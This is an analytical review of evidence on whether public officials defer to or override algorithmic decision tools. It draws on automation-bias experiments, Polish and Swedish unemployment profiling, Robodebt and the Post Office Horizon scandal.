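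The finding of no difference between algorithm and consultants is also imprecise. If the true rate for the consultants in study 1 was 11.9%, the interval allows a rate for the algorithm of about 7% to 18%. Combining the two citizen samples narrows this to between 8% and 15%. The researchers planned study 1 on the assumption that 30% would follow the consultants. Far fewer did, so the comparison depends on 34 people in one group and 37 in the other. It would have revealed a large automation bias but could have missed a modest one, which would still affect many people in an agency that decides thousands of cases.

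About a quarter of the citizens could not say afterwards whether an algorithm or consultants had produced the score, which would blur any difference between the groups. Leaving these people out gave much the same result, with wider intervals. In studies 1 and 2 the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, which removed 305 of 910 people in study 1. Such exclusions are normal in online surveys, but they may remove the people who decide as a hurried official would. Study 3 had no attention check, and its participants followed the score even less often, so the exclusions probably don't explain the low rates among citizens.

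A single hypothetical decision also lacks most of the conditions thought to produce automation bias. The evaluation appeared next to the score, so checking the score took no effort. Participants had no other cases waiting and no supervisor who would ask why they had overridden the system. They had never used the tool before, so they could not have formed a habit of accepting its advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that usually perform well, and they suggest experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly.

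### Police officers and escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, *Public Administration Review*, 2023) tested police officers on a task closer to their own work. Four local Dutch police departments sent an online survey to about 400 officers in May 2021, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), giving 294 responses in total. In each scenario, officers had to help close off the area around the crime and chose between two locations on a map. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of the locations.

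The researchers randomly varied whether the advice agreed with ordinary police judgement and whether the system gave a reason. They had established police judgement through interviews, in which officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape in fast cars by the motorway. Advice to wait near the motorway therefore agreed with police judgement, and advice to wait at the other location went against it. When the system gave a reason for choosing the motorway, it was simply that robbery suspects often flee that way.

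Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, using statements such as "I trust that the AI gave a correct recommendation". The table gives the average ratings.

| Recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes against police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Agrees with police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement between the system's recommendations and police judgement raised trust by about 0.38 points (interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds that an officer would go where the system recommended, but the interval was wide, from 1% to 62%.

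Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI, and that they trust and follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The first conclusion is reasonable. The second needs qualifying, because the analysis tests whether agreement affected officers' ratings of trust, but does not compare how often they followed confirming and contradicting advice. Trust was only correlated with following the advice, so officers who already preferred a location may have both chosen it and rated the advice more highly.

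The ratings don't show that officers distrusted unwelcome advice, either. Even when the recommendation went against police judgement and came without a reason, their average rating was 4.73, above the scale's midpoint of 4. An officer could give that rating whether or not she would go to the location the system recommended.

The design of the scale may explain some of the effect. An officer who thinks the robbers took the motorway will give a lower rating to the statement that the AI "gave a correct recommendation" when it sends her somewhere else. This may be reasonable, because her knowledge of how robbers escape is evidence, and a tool that contradicts good evidence deserves less trust. The scenarios did not reveal where the offenders had gone, so it is impossible to tell whether the officers' scepticism would have caught errors or led them to reject good advice. The researchers also left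 out of their analysis a group of officers who had received no recommendation. That group could have shown where officers would have gone without the system, and so how much it changed their choices.

The result for explanations matters because many people hope that explaining a model's output will help officials use it well. The interval runs from a fall in trust of about 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so a large increase is unlikely but a small one is possible. Selten and colleagues tested only one kind of explanation, a short reason for each recommendation, and they suggest that other kinds may work differently. The test also can't show whether explanations help officers spot mistakes, because an explanation that did so would raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, which might leave average trust unchanged.

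Selten and colleagues argue that officers who compare advice with what they know can correct some of a faulty system's errors. They add that officers are unlikely to correct errors that match their own biases, and that a carefully designed system may fail to change officers' minds when the officers are wrong.

### West Point cadets and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) used a task with a known right answer, unlike the Dutch studies. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds per picture to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail against a guide. After their first answer, they received advice in most rounds from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.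 The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

They compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same experiment in 2022. These people were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and came from nine countries, including the United States. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with advice (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the civilians (143 of 1,592). These shares include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (interval 15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for age, sex, practice results and views of AI.

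The cadets trusted AI about as much as the civilians did, with average scores of 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower trust does not explain why they resisted wrong advice. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to agree that AI is more accurate than people. They also took more notice of what the researchers told them about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was said to be still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers, which matches the Dutch results for citizens.

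Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience of AI make such judgement more likely, though they say they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The surveys were three years apart, during which AI use grew rapidly, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for taking part. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they were right 77% of the time, while civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice results, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

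Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and take this as evidence that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. These figures are doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. The paper says these rounds were excluded, but each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it must include nearly all of them. "Following" meant switching to the recommended answer, so a cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept her answer seems to have counted as rejecting it. Measuring only disagreements, as Guo and colleagues recommend, would avoid this problem.

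Cadets are not yet serving officers, and identifying aircraft from three features has little in common with deciding whether a claimant had good cause for a late application. The study also covers only commission errors, because its design gave participants no chance to make omission errors.

### Where people do defer

Other experiments have found that people often defer to automated advice. The students in Skitka's flight simulation, for example, followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though they could have checked their gauges. A literature review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and attributes much of the difference to the participants. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks,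 and gave them decisions they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers have an incentive to finish quickly. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only thirteen studies, and the review's groups of bias-finding studies add up to ten instead of nine. Three of the bias-finding studies used experts on realistic tasks and still found some bias, though much less. Expertise would help explain why cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, and why police officers compared the system's advice with what they knew about robbers. It doesn't explain why the Dutch citizens, who came from a commercial survey panel and had no training in personnel decisions, overrode the score about as readily as the civil servants did.

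The citizens had a clear reason to doubt the score, written next to it in plain language. Checking is often harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Skitka's students also had to make an effort to check, because they had to look away from their other tasks to read the gauges. A benefits caseworker who doubts a fraud score may have to request bank statements and wait a week for them. In the labelling experiment, participants with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors, so opinions of AI can matter even though they did not predict errors in the aircraft task.

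Experience with the tool may also matter. The aid in Skitka's experiment was nearly always right, so the students had many chances to learn that checking rarely found an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, and the Dutch participants made only one to three decisions each, so neither group had much chance to become complacent.

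A busy caseworker has the expertise of the people who resisted wrong advice, but also the workload and habits of those who accepted it. None of these experiments gave serving officials a long run of mostly correct recommendations with a few wrong ones among them, which is what she would see every week from a good fraud model.

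## How often do officials override decision-support tools in practice?

From 2014 to 2019, staff at Poland's job centres could change the category that a computer gave each unemployed person, but early figures show that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. This low rate may reflect working conditions more than blind trust, since many job centres thought the tool useless. Staff had a few minutes for each person and had to justify every change in writing, and some got the result they wanted by entering different answers. Most experiments with officials did not find blind trust, and in a separate interview study, front-line officials rarely deferred to their tools.

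Many governments rely on officials to catch a tool's mistakes, and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes human oversight as a central part of efforts around the world to regulate such software. But a right to override the tool protects people only if officials can realistically use it.

### Three profiles in Polish job centres

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the Polish tool sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" using 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. Each answer had a score, and the scores went into two totals, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness".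 The system was rule-based, because people had set the scores and the software did not learn from past cases.

The profile decided what help a person could apply for. People in profile I, whom the tool rated the most employable, had limited options but could seek a subsidy to start a business. People in profile II had access to the widest range of programmes. People in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, could not apply for any of the regular programmes. Job centres could offer them special programmes or outsourced services instead, but seldom did. Nobody could appeal against a profile, so a counsellor's willingness to change it mattered a great deal.

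According to ministry figures from 2015, counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles the computer assigned, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a 2019 article from a group that monitors automated decisions, gives a figure of just under 1 in 100 from early statistics. Later research puts the share below 4%.

Half the counsellors had overridden the tool at least once, although only 0.58% of cases were changed. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014. If each had profiled that many, 0.58% would be about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who had ever made one. Many counsellors evidently knew how to override the tool and were prepared to do it once or twice, but very few can have done it routinely.

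### What it cost to disagree

A counsellor could accept the computer's profile without explanation, but if she changed it, she had to type a justification, which the ministry could review. The software also displayed a warning that it registered all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the justification requirement as one reason for the low rate of changes, because writing a justification took time and exposed the counsellor to checks. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

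In December 2014 the average interview lasted only 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. The reform had given job centres new duties without improving their staffing, and at the start they had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals. Many interviews also took place in open-plan or shared offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention an illness or a debt.

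If a justification took five minutes to write, a single override would have taken longer than most interviews, while other people waited outside. A counsellor might therefore accept a profile she doubted, and her decision would look the same in the ministry's statistics as that of a colleague who had thought the case through and agreed.

In its training materials, the ministry also told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy" between an unemployed person's attitude and his answers. The materials described the unemployed as people who might lie to get services, and the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from claimants. A counsellor who followed this advice would override profiles to catch dishonest claimants, and would have had little encouragement to look for mistakes in the formula.

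The national figures can't show how much each of these pressures contributed, because the warning and the written justification applied in every office. Staffing varied between offices, so comparing override rates in well-staffed and overstretched offices could help separate the effect of workload from that of the justification.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in a later preprint, *How Context Matters*, that earlier research on over-reliance concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. In her study of the Polish tool, she groups the influences on front-line oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The green warning, for example, would belong to technology and the caseload to organisation. If she is right, the same counsellor might override a tool often in one office and almost never in another.

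### Changes that left no record

Counsellors could also influence a profile before the software calculated it. One question, about what made it difficult for a person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. These did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although people often mentioned both. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with a homeless client. Some picked the answer that seemed closest. One ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the missing address. Others looked for a further difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. Still others made sure the client ended up in profile III whatever the automated scoring produced.

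Other questions left just as much room for judgement. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day or move abroad, but only for a good wage, and the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as being "ready" to do so. Some counsellors read the questions aloud as written, others rephrased them in everyday language, and some skipped those they thought they could already answer. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

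*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes three ways job-centre staff used a tool that profiled unemployed people. Many accepted the computer's decision as final, others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on interviews, documents and statistics to explain why staff were critical of the tool but reluctant to override it. Part of the explanation is that they worked around it in ways that remained invisible instead of openly correcting the result.

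The 0.58% figure therefore understates, by an unknown amount, how often staff shaped the outcome. Not all of this discretion was resistance, because even a counsellor who fully trusted the formula would still have had to interpret a vague question or a conditional answer. The discretion also did not always help the client. A homeless person whom a counsellor steered into profile III lost access to the regular programmes without knowing that the counsellor's judgement was the reason.

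A recorded override includes a reason that a supervisor or a court can read. When an official alters an answer instead, no reason is recorded and the profile looks like the computer's work. By making open disagreement difficult, the ministry may have led some officials to do this, which was harder to check.

Even a complete count of overrides would not show whose results officials change. Kentucky, for example, made risk scores for defendants mandatory in 2011, but a statewide average override rate would hide whether judges followed the scores more often for some defendants than for others.

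### Was the Polish tool simply right?

There are strong reasons to doubt that the Polish tool's classifications were sound, so its low override rate is not good news. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the tool did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable. The designers had misapplied a psychometric model, misconceived the main variable, and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

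The ministry's internal documents show some of those assumptions. The designers tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. The ministry later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, a larger share than counsellors ever changed on the record. This is an example of discretion moving away from the official who handles the case, since the people who adjusted the formula had not met anyone they reclassified. HIIG puts the actual shares at 2% for profile I, 65% for profile II and 33% for profile III, which matches neither plan.

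Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the tool ineffective and capable of leading to discrimination. Its scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to land in profile III. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system needed changing. (GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a civil-society report, gives the 44% as a share of staff instead.)

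None of this gives an error rate, because no later event proves that somebody "belonged" in profile III. Still, it is hard to believe that 99 of every 100 profiles should have been left unchanged when so many of the offices using the tool thought poorly of it. Workload and the fear of having to justify a change explain the low override rate better than accuracy does.

In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the tool could use, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. The Tribunal decided the case on this procedural point, so it did not settle whether the counsellors' power to change a profile had been a real safeguard.

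### Sweden's rules for disagreeing

The Swedish Public Employment Service went further than Poland and told its caseworkers to follow the software in most cases. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, examined the agency's tool, BÄR, using agency documents, correspondence and 15 interviews with managers, strategists and officials. BÄR helps decide who can join Prepare and Match, a programme in which outside providers offer jobseekers training or guidance. The agency launched the programme in 2020 and extended it nationwide in 2021.

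| | Polish profiling tool | Swedish BÄR |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Rule-based scoring | Predictive model (a neural network) |
| Decision | Which help an unemployed person can apply for | Whether a jobseeker can join Prepare and Match |
| Period | 2014 to 2019 | From 2020, with a second version of the programme from April 2023 |
| What changing a result requires | A typed justification, which the software records | Contact with a special working group, if the result is negative |
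| Source | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska | Berman and colleagues |

BÄR, which was trained on 1.1 million past profiles, estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. It combines this estimate with the length of the person's current unemployment to class them as too near the job market to need the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market and in need of further investigation. Caseworkers must contact a special working group within the agency to admit someone BÄR has turned down. The case-management system also drafts the wording of the decision, and the agency tells caseworkers not to change it.

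These rules are not evidence of how often Swedish caseworkers override BÄR, but they would make a low rate very hard to interpret. A caseworker who follows a recommendation because her employer has told her to may have no opinion of the software. The rules even require caseworkers to depart from BÄR in one situation. If a jobseeker reports that she will no longer be unemployed within three months, the caseworker should not offer the programme, whatever BÄR recommends. If an agency counted such cases as overrides, its override rate would include caseworkers who were following the rules.

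The agency also has BÄR randomly reverse some results in cases close to a threshold, so that it can study the programme's effects. If a caseworker corrected one of these results, her decision would match the model's estimate, but a simple log would record it as an override.

BÄR's accuracy gives a better idea of how many overrides might be justified. When the agency tested it on past cases, it was right in 68% of them. A case counted as right if BÄR classed the person as too near the job market and they had found work after six months, or if it placed them in either of the other groups and they had not. A tool that treated everyone as needing support would have scored 82%, because most registered jobseekers do not find work within six months. Berman and colleagues explain that the agency sets BÄR's thresholds partly to fit its budget and its targets for the number of participants.

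Their figures for men and women imply roughly the following result for every 100 jobseekers.

| BÄR's judgement | Still unemployed after six months | In work after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Needs support | 55 | 5 |
| Too near the job market | 27 | 13 |

BÄR was nearly always right when it classified someone as needing support. But about two-thirds of the people it classified as too near the job market for support were still unemployed six months later. By the agency's own test, therefore, the recommendations most likely to be wrong are among those that caseworkers can reverse only through the special working group. A caseworker who reversed one would often be right about the person, but would use up a place that the agency had not budgeted for.

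A caseworker who overrides a tool still has to pick the right people, and the evidence on whether caseworkers can do this is mixed. In one agency study, caseworkers identified only about 10% of the people who went on to long-term unemployment, while a simple statistical model identified about 60%. The model also wrongly predicted long-term unemployment for about 15% of the people who avoided it, compared with 3% for the caseworkers. Adding caseworkers' ratings of motivation, social competence and work competence to the model did not improve its predictions. Berman and colleagues suggest that overrides based on such impressions might not improve decisions either, though they stress that this needs testing.

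When the Danish employment service trained a model on administrative data and jobseekers' answers to questions, however, the best predictor was the jobseeker's own estimate of how long she would be unemployed. BÄR does not use this information. A Swedish caseworker who asked for the jobseeker's estimate might therefore learn something the model lacks, and so have good reason to override its recommendation.

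### What officials say they do with their tools

Interviews give a different impression from the Polish statistics. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* draws on interviews in which front-line officials described in depth how they used algorithmic decision tools. Of the three types of use Snow identifies, the most common was combining the tool with one's own judgement, for which she coins the word "artificing". Ignoring the tool came next, and deferring to it was rare.

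Snow identifies five conditions that appear to influence which of these an official does:

- how well she understands the tool
- how she regards human judgement
- whether she sees value in the tool
- whether she has opportunities to modify it
- whether it fits her expectations

Several of these conditions were poor in Poland. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016, so staff would have struggled to understand why a person had received a given profile. Many job centres saw no value in the tool, and most wanted it changed. Policymakers had promoted it as an "objective" replacement for the "subjective" assessments of front-line staff, which is unlikely to have encouraged counsellors to put their own judgement first. On a natural reading of Snow's list, most of this should have led staff to ignore the tool. Yet they accepted its results on the record,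 probably because the software would not let them ignore it. Every client had to have a profile, and staff could openly disagree with it only by giving a justification. The five conditions may predict how officials would like to use a tool better than they predict what officials do when their employer has made one of the choices harder.

Interviews and records could also differ without anyone being mistaken. A counsellor might read each file, look at the tool's result, and agree with it in 99 cases out of 100. She would truthfully tell an interviewer that she combines the tool with her own judgement, but her record would be the same as that of a colleague who accepted 99 results without reading them.

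Interviews have a weakness too, because professionals may not like to admit that they leave decisions to a computer. The 2022 Polish study is valuable partly because it used both interviews and statistics about the same tool. It found critical opinions but very few overrides, a mismatch that neither source would have revealed alone. Snow's interviews can't be checked against the Polish records, because they concern other officials and other tools. They are good evidence that many officials think of a tool as one source among several, but weaker evidence of how often officials miss a tool's mistakes.

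### Resistance before a tool reaches the front line

Officials can also reject a tool before anyone can override it. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people in late 2016, mostly public servants and contractors who built predictive models or managed such projects. The interviewees worked in five OECD countries other than the United States, in fields such as tax, policing and child protection. An analytics lead at a tax agency said that people who commissioned models tended "to lose faith" if their favourite risk indicators were missing, even before they looked at the results.

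Modellers at two tax agencies could build neural networks and other complex models, but often chose simpler ones because colleagues more readily accepted models whose logic they understood. Such choices affect what override rates can measure, because agencies collect these rates only for tools that managers have agreed to introduce, and managers may have agreed partly because the tools fitted what the office already believed. However, these accounts come from modellers and project managers, and describe the reactions of internal clients more than those of caseworkers.

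One of the modellers, in a regional police department, was building a system to predict road accidents from 40 million records. Because very few records involved a crash, the system appeared almost 100% accurate, which impressed senior managers. But only about one in five of its warnings was correct. An officer who ignored a warning would usually see no accident that day and might conclude that she had been right, even if a one-in-five chance of a crash was well worth a patrol.

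A contractor built a risk score for knife crime among gang members, and the police department that hired him wanted to know whether it could provide information the department did not already have. Officers would rarely have overridden a score that only matched their own judgement, but such a score would also have changed very few decisions. To be worth its cost, the model had to contradict experienced officers some of the time, and they would be most inclined to reject it in those cases.

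## Do officials treat AI differently from older rule-based software?

The tax-agency modellers who chose simple models did so because colleagues more readily accepted logic they could follow. A Dutch experiment offers some support for this preference. Participants decided slightly more immigration cases correctly with rules they could inspect than with a machine-learning recommendation, but most of them were students, and only the rules came with reasons. Two of the best-known failures of government software, Robodebt in Australia and Horizon in the UK, involved no AI. Calling a system "AI" can change what people say about it, but in the fullest test of labels, the system's task mattered more than its label.

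### Thirty immigration cases

The Dutch immigration service introduced an automated decision-making system in 2010. Several Dutch municipalities also use software built on "business rules", the industry's term for conditions that people write into code. When machine learning became popular, these organisations considered switching to it. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) compared how well people decide with each kind of tool.

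Participants used a computer to grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit. The files included details such as the applicant's country of origin, age, income and reasons for coming to the Netherlands. Janssen and colleagues used only cases whose outcome nobody had contested, so that each had a correct answer. They showed participants the relevant law at the start.

In one condition, participants had only the file and an explanation of how to decide. In another, business rules produced a recommendation, and participants could look at the rules and the data behind it. In the machine-learning condition, they saw a recommendation and an estimate of its certainty but no reasons, though they could still check the recommendation by studying the file.

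Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the two tools made equal numbers of errors. The rules failed on exceptions that nobody had coded and on ambiguous wording. The machine-learning model failed because it had learned partly from skewed data and missed subtle differences between cases. The researchers also deliberately entered some incorrect data. Participants did not know how often the tools were wrong and got no feedback on their decisions during the session. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

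| Participants | No tool | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants didn't follow the tools blindly. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have decided about 15 cases correctly, and participants averaged about ten more. With the rule-based tool, they made 4.2 mistakes on average, so they followed at most 28% of the 15 wrong recommendations. For machine learning, the same calculation gives at most 36%. Both shares may be lower, because some mistakes may have come from rejecting good advice.

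The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss but still improved decisions, possibly because some of its errors were obvious and others complex. Suppose that ten of the 15 wrong recommendations were obviously wrong. A participant who rejected those ten and accepted the other 20 without further thought would get 25 cases right, close to the actual averages, while missing all five complex errors. The scores therefore rule out blind acceptance, but they don't show that participants checked the advice carefully.

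### How much the comparison can show

The advantage of the rules over machine learning was 1.15 cases out of 30, but this difference is uncertain. Janssen and colleagues found a clear overall difference between the three conditions but report no separate test of rules against machine learning. A rough calculation from their published variances gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.2 cases, and a standard correction for comparing three conditions widens it enough to include zero. This calculation assumes 180 separate participants, as the design outline implies. Another passage suggests that there were far fewer people and that they worked in more than one condition, which would require a different calculation.

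Even if the difference is real, the kind of software may not have caused it. Only the rules came with visible reasons, so a model with visible reasons might have done just as well, and hidden rules might have done worse. Participants could also look at the data the rules had used, which would have helped them spot incorrect entries. Only the machine-learning advice came with a certainty estimate, which may have made wrong recommendations more convincing. Some errors may also have been harder to spot than others, because a missing exception could be easier to notice than the effect of skewed data.

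Janssen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the transparency of the rules. This is plausible, but testing it would have required presenting both kinds of software with and without reasons, and with the same wrong recommendations. Selten and colleagues varied explanations separately in their police experiment and found no significant effect on trust.

Experience made a larger difference than either tool. Experienced participants averaged 26.21 correct decisions, and inexperienced participants averaged 22.89. Experienced participants without a tool did slightly better than inexperienced ones with the rule-based tool. Janssen and colleagues could not find enough decision-makers at the immigration service, so they recruited students on master's programmes that prepare people for government work. They counted international students as experienced because these students had applied for a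 Dutch visa themselves, so the result may not apply to trained officials.

A former applicant knows the requirements from having applied, but may never have had to justify a refusal or work through a backlog. About a quarter of the students said they had some experience of public administration, but that was not the main basis for the grouping. Some civil servants also took part, and their results looked similar to the students', but there were too few civil servants for a statistical comparison.

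Participants' scores also varied less when they had a tool, and least with the rules. Janssen and colleagues take this as a sign of more consistent decisions, which would matter to applicants because their chances should not depend on which official handles the case. This evidence is weak because scores near the maximum have less room to vary. Similar scores also don't necessarily mean similar decisions, since two people with 26 correct decisions out of 30 may have made their four mistakes in different cases.

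The experiment did not measure trust, as Janssen and colleagues acknowledge. Participants may have trusted machine learning too much and accepted more of its wrong advice, or trusted it too little and rejected more of its good advice, and either would have lowered their scores.

Janssen and colleagues advise organisations with rule-based systems to be reluctant to replace them with machine learning. Their result alone can't support this advice, because they gave both tools the same error rate, and a real choice would depend on how often each tool is wrong as well as how easily officials notice. For example, if an office's rules are wrong in ten cases out of 100 and officials catch six of the errors, four mistakes remain. If a model is wrong in four cases and officials catch only one, three mistakes remain, even though officials are much better at checking the rules.

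### Robodebt: a mistake that staff could see

The participants in the Dutch experiment could inspect the rules and reject a recommendation. Officials may be unable to do either. In other cases, they may see a mistake but be unable to stop it, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid benefits. A person's entitlement depended on her fortnightly earnings, but tax office records showed her income over a longer period, usually a year. If she did not supply more detail, the scheme could divide her annual income by 26 and treat the result as her earnings in every fortnight.

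For example, a person might have no work for the first half of the year and claim a benefit for 13 fortnights, then find a job and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation counts that amount as income in each fortnight when she was unemployed, and so produces a debt even though she reported her income correctly. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which many people who claim benefits for part of a year don't have.

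Anyone who can do one division and knows the basic benefit rules could find this mistake without understanding machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, showed that people inside government had found it early. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she raised her concerns with senior managers in 2017.

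Some front-line staff therefore did not accept the software's results uncritically. Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated differences between tax and benefit records, for example by asking employers for details. Robodebt removed much of this work and left benefit recipients to prove that the average was wrong. Officers who knew that averaging was unreliable had fewer chances to correct a case before a debt notice went out.

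Managers saw the scheme differently, or at least said they did. The department had used averaging before, in a more limited way, and maintained that it had not changed how it assessed income. This was misleading, because the scheme applied the old calculation to far more people with far less checking. A manager who sincerely saw the scheme as established practice would have had little reason to ask for a new review. But some managers knew of the legal advice, so misplaced trust in the software can't fully explain their decisions.

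Robodebt is thus weak evidence of automation bias among officials, but good evidence that a readable rule is not enough to prevent unlawful claims. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement covering about 433,000 people, from whom the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion. In November 2023 the government accepted, at least in principle, the commission's call for a legal framework for automated decisions, and it opened a consultation on one a year later.

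### Horizon and the belief that computers work properly

The British Post Office's Horizon software also followed instructions written by people, but the people it harmed could not read them. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated accounts for thousands of local branches. If it showed more money than a branch actually held, the Post Office could demand the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, or prosecute. Computer Weekly's *Post Office inquiry must examine rule on IT evidence* reports that 736 sub-postmasters were prosecuted over 15 years. Errors in the software had caused some of the shortfalls.

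Horizon was an accounting system and did not recommend prosecutions, but investigators and managers at the state-owned Post Office used its figures as evidence of wrongdoing. A sub-postmaster could see that her accounts did not balance, but she could not see the code that produced the figure. This made Horizon closer to an opaque model than to the business rules in the Dutch experiment. The same was true of Poland's profiling tool, whose scoring rules were secret until a court intervened. Officials who use a rule-based program may therefore not be able to check its reasoning.

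A change in English law made Horizon's figures even harder to question. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", and the repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Gazette. Since then, the courts of England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office had supported the repeal during the Law Commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

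In *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that this presumption rests on two false beliefs: that most computer errors are apparent to the user, and that most errors come from what the user enters. Someone who holds the first belief will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the figures are right, and someone who holds the second will blame the user when the figures look strange.

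Both beliefs worked against Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster tried for theft. She could show that her accounts did not balance, but could not say what was wrong with Horizon. According to Marshall, the prosecution taunted her for this, and the jury convicted her. He thinks a software bug almost certainly caused the shortfall. The presumption allowed her to produce evidence against the computer, but only the Post Office had the relevant information.

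It is less clear what the Post Office's own staff believed, because sincere belief is hard to distinguish from dishonesty in this case. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in its first volume in July 2025 that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that the system's data were always accurate. An investigator who heard only this official position might have sincerely trusted the figures, but a manager who knew about the bugs could not have trusted them in the same way, whatever she said in public.

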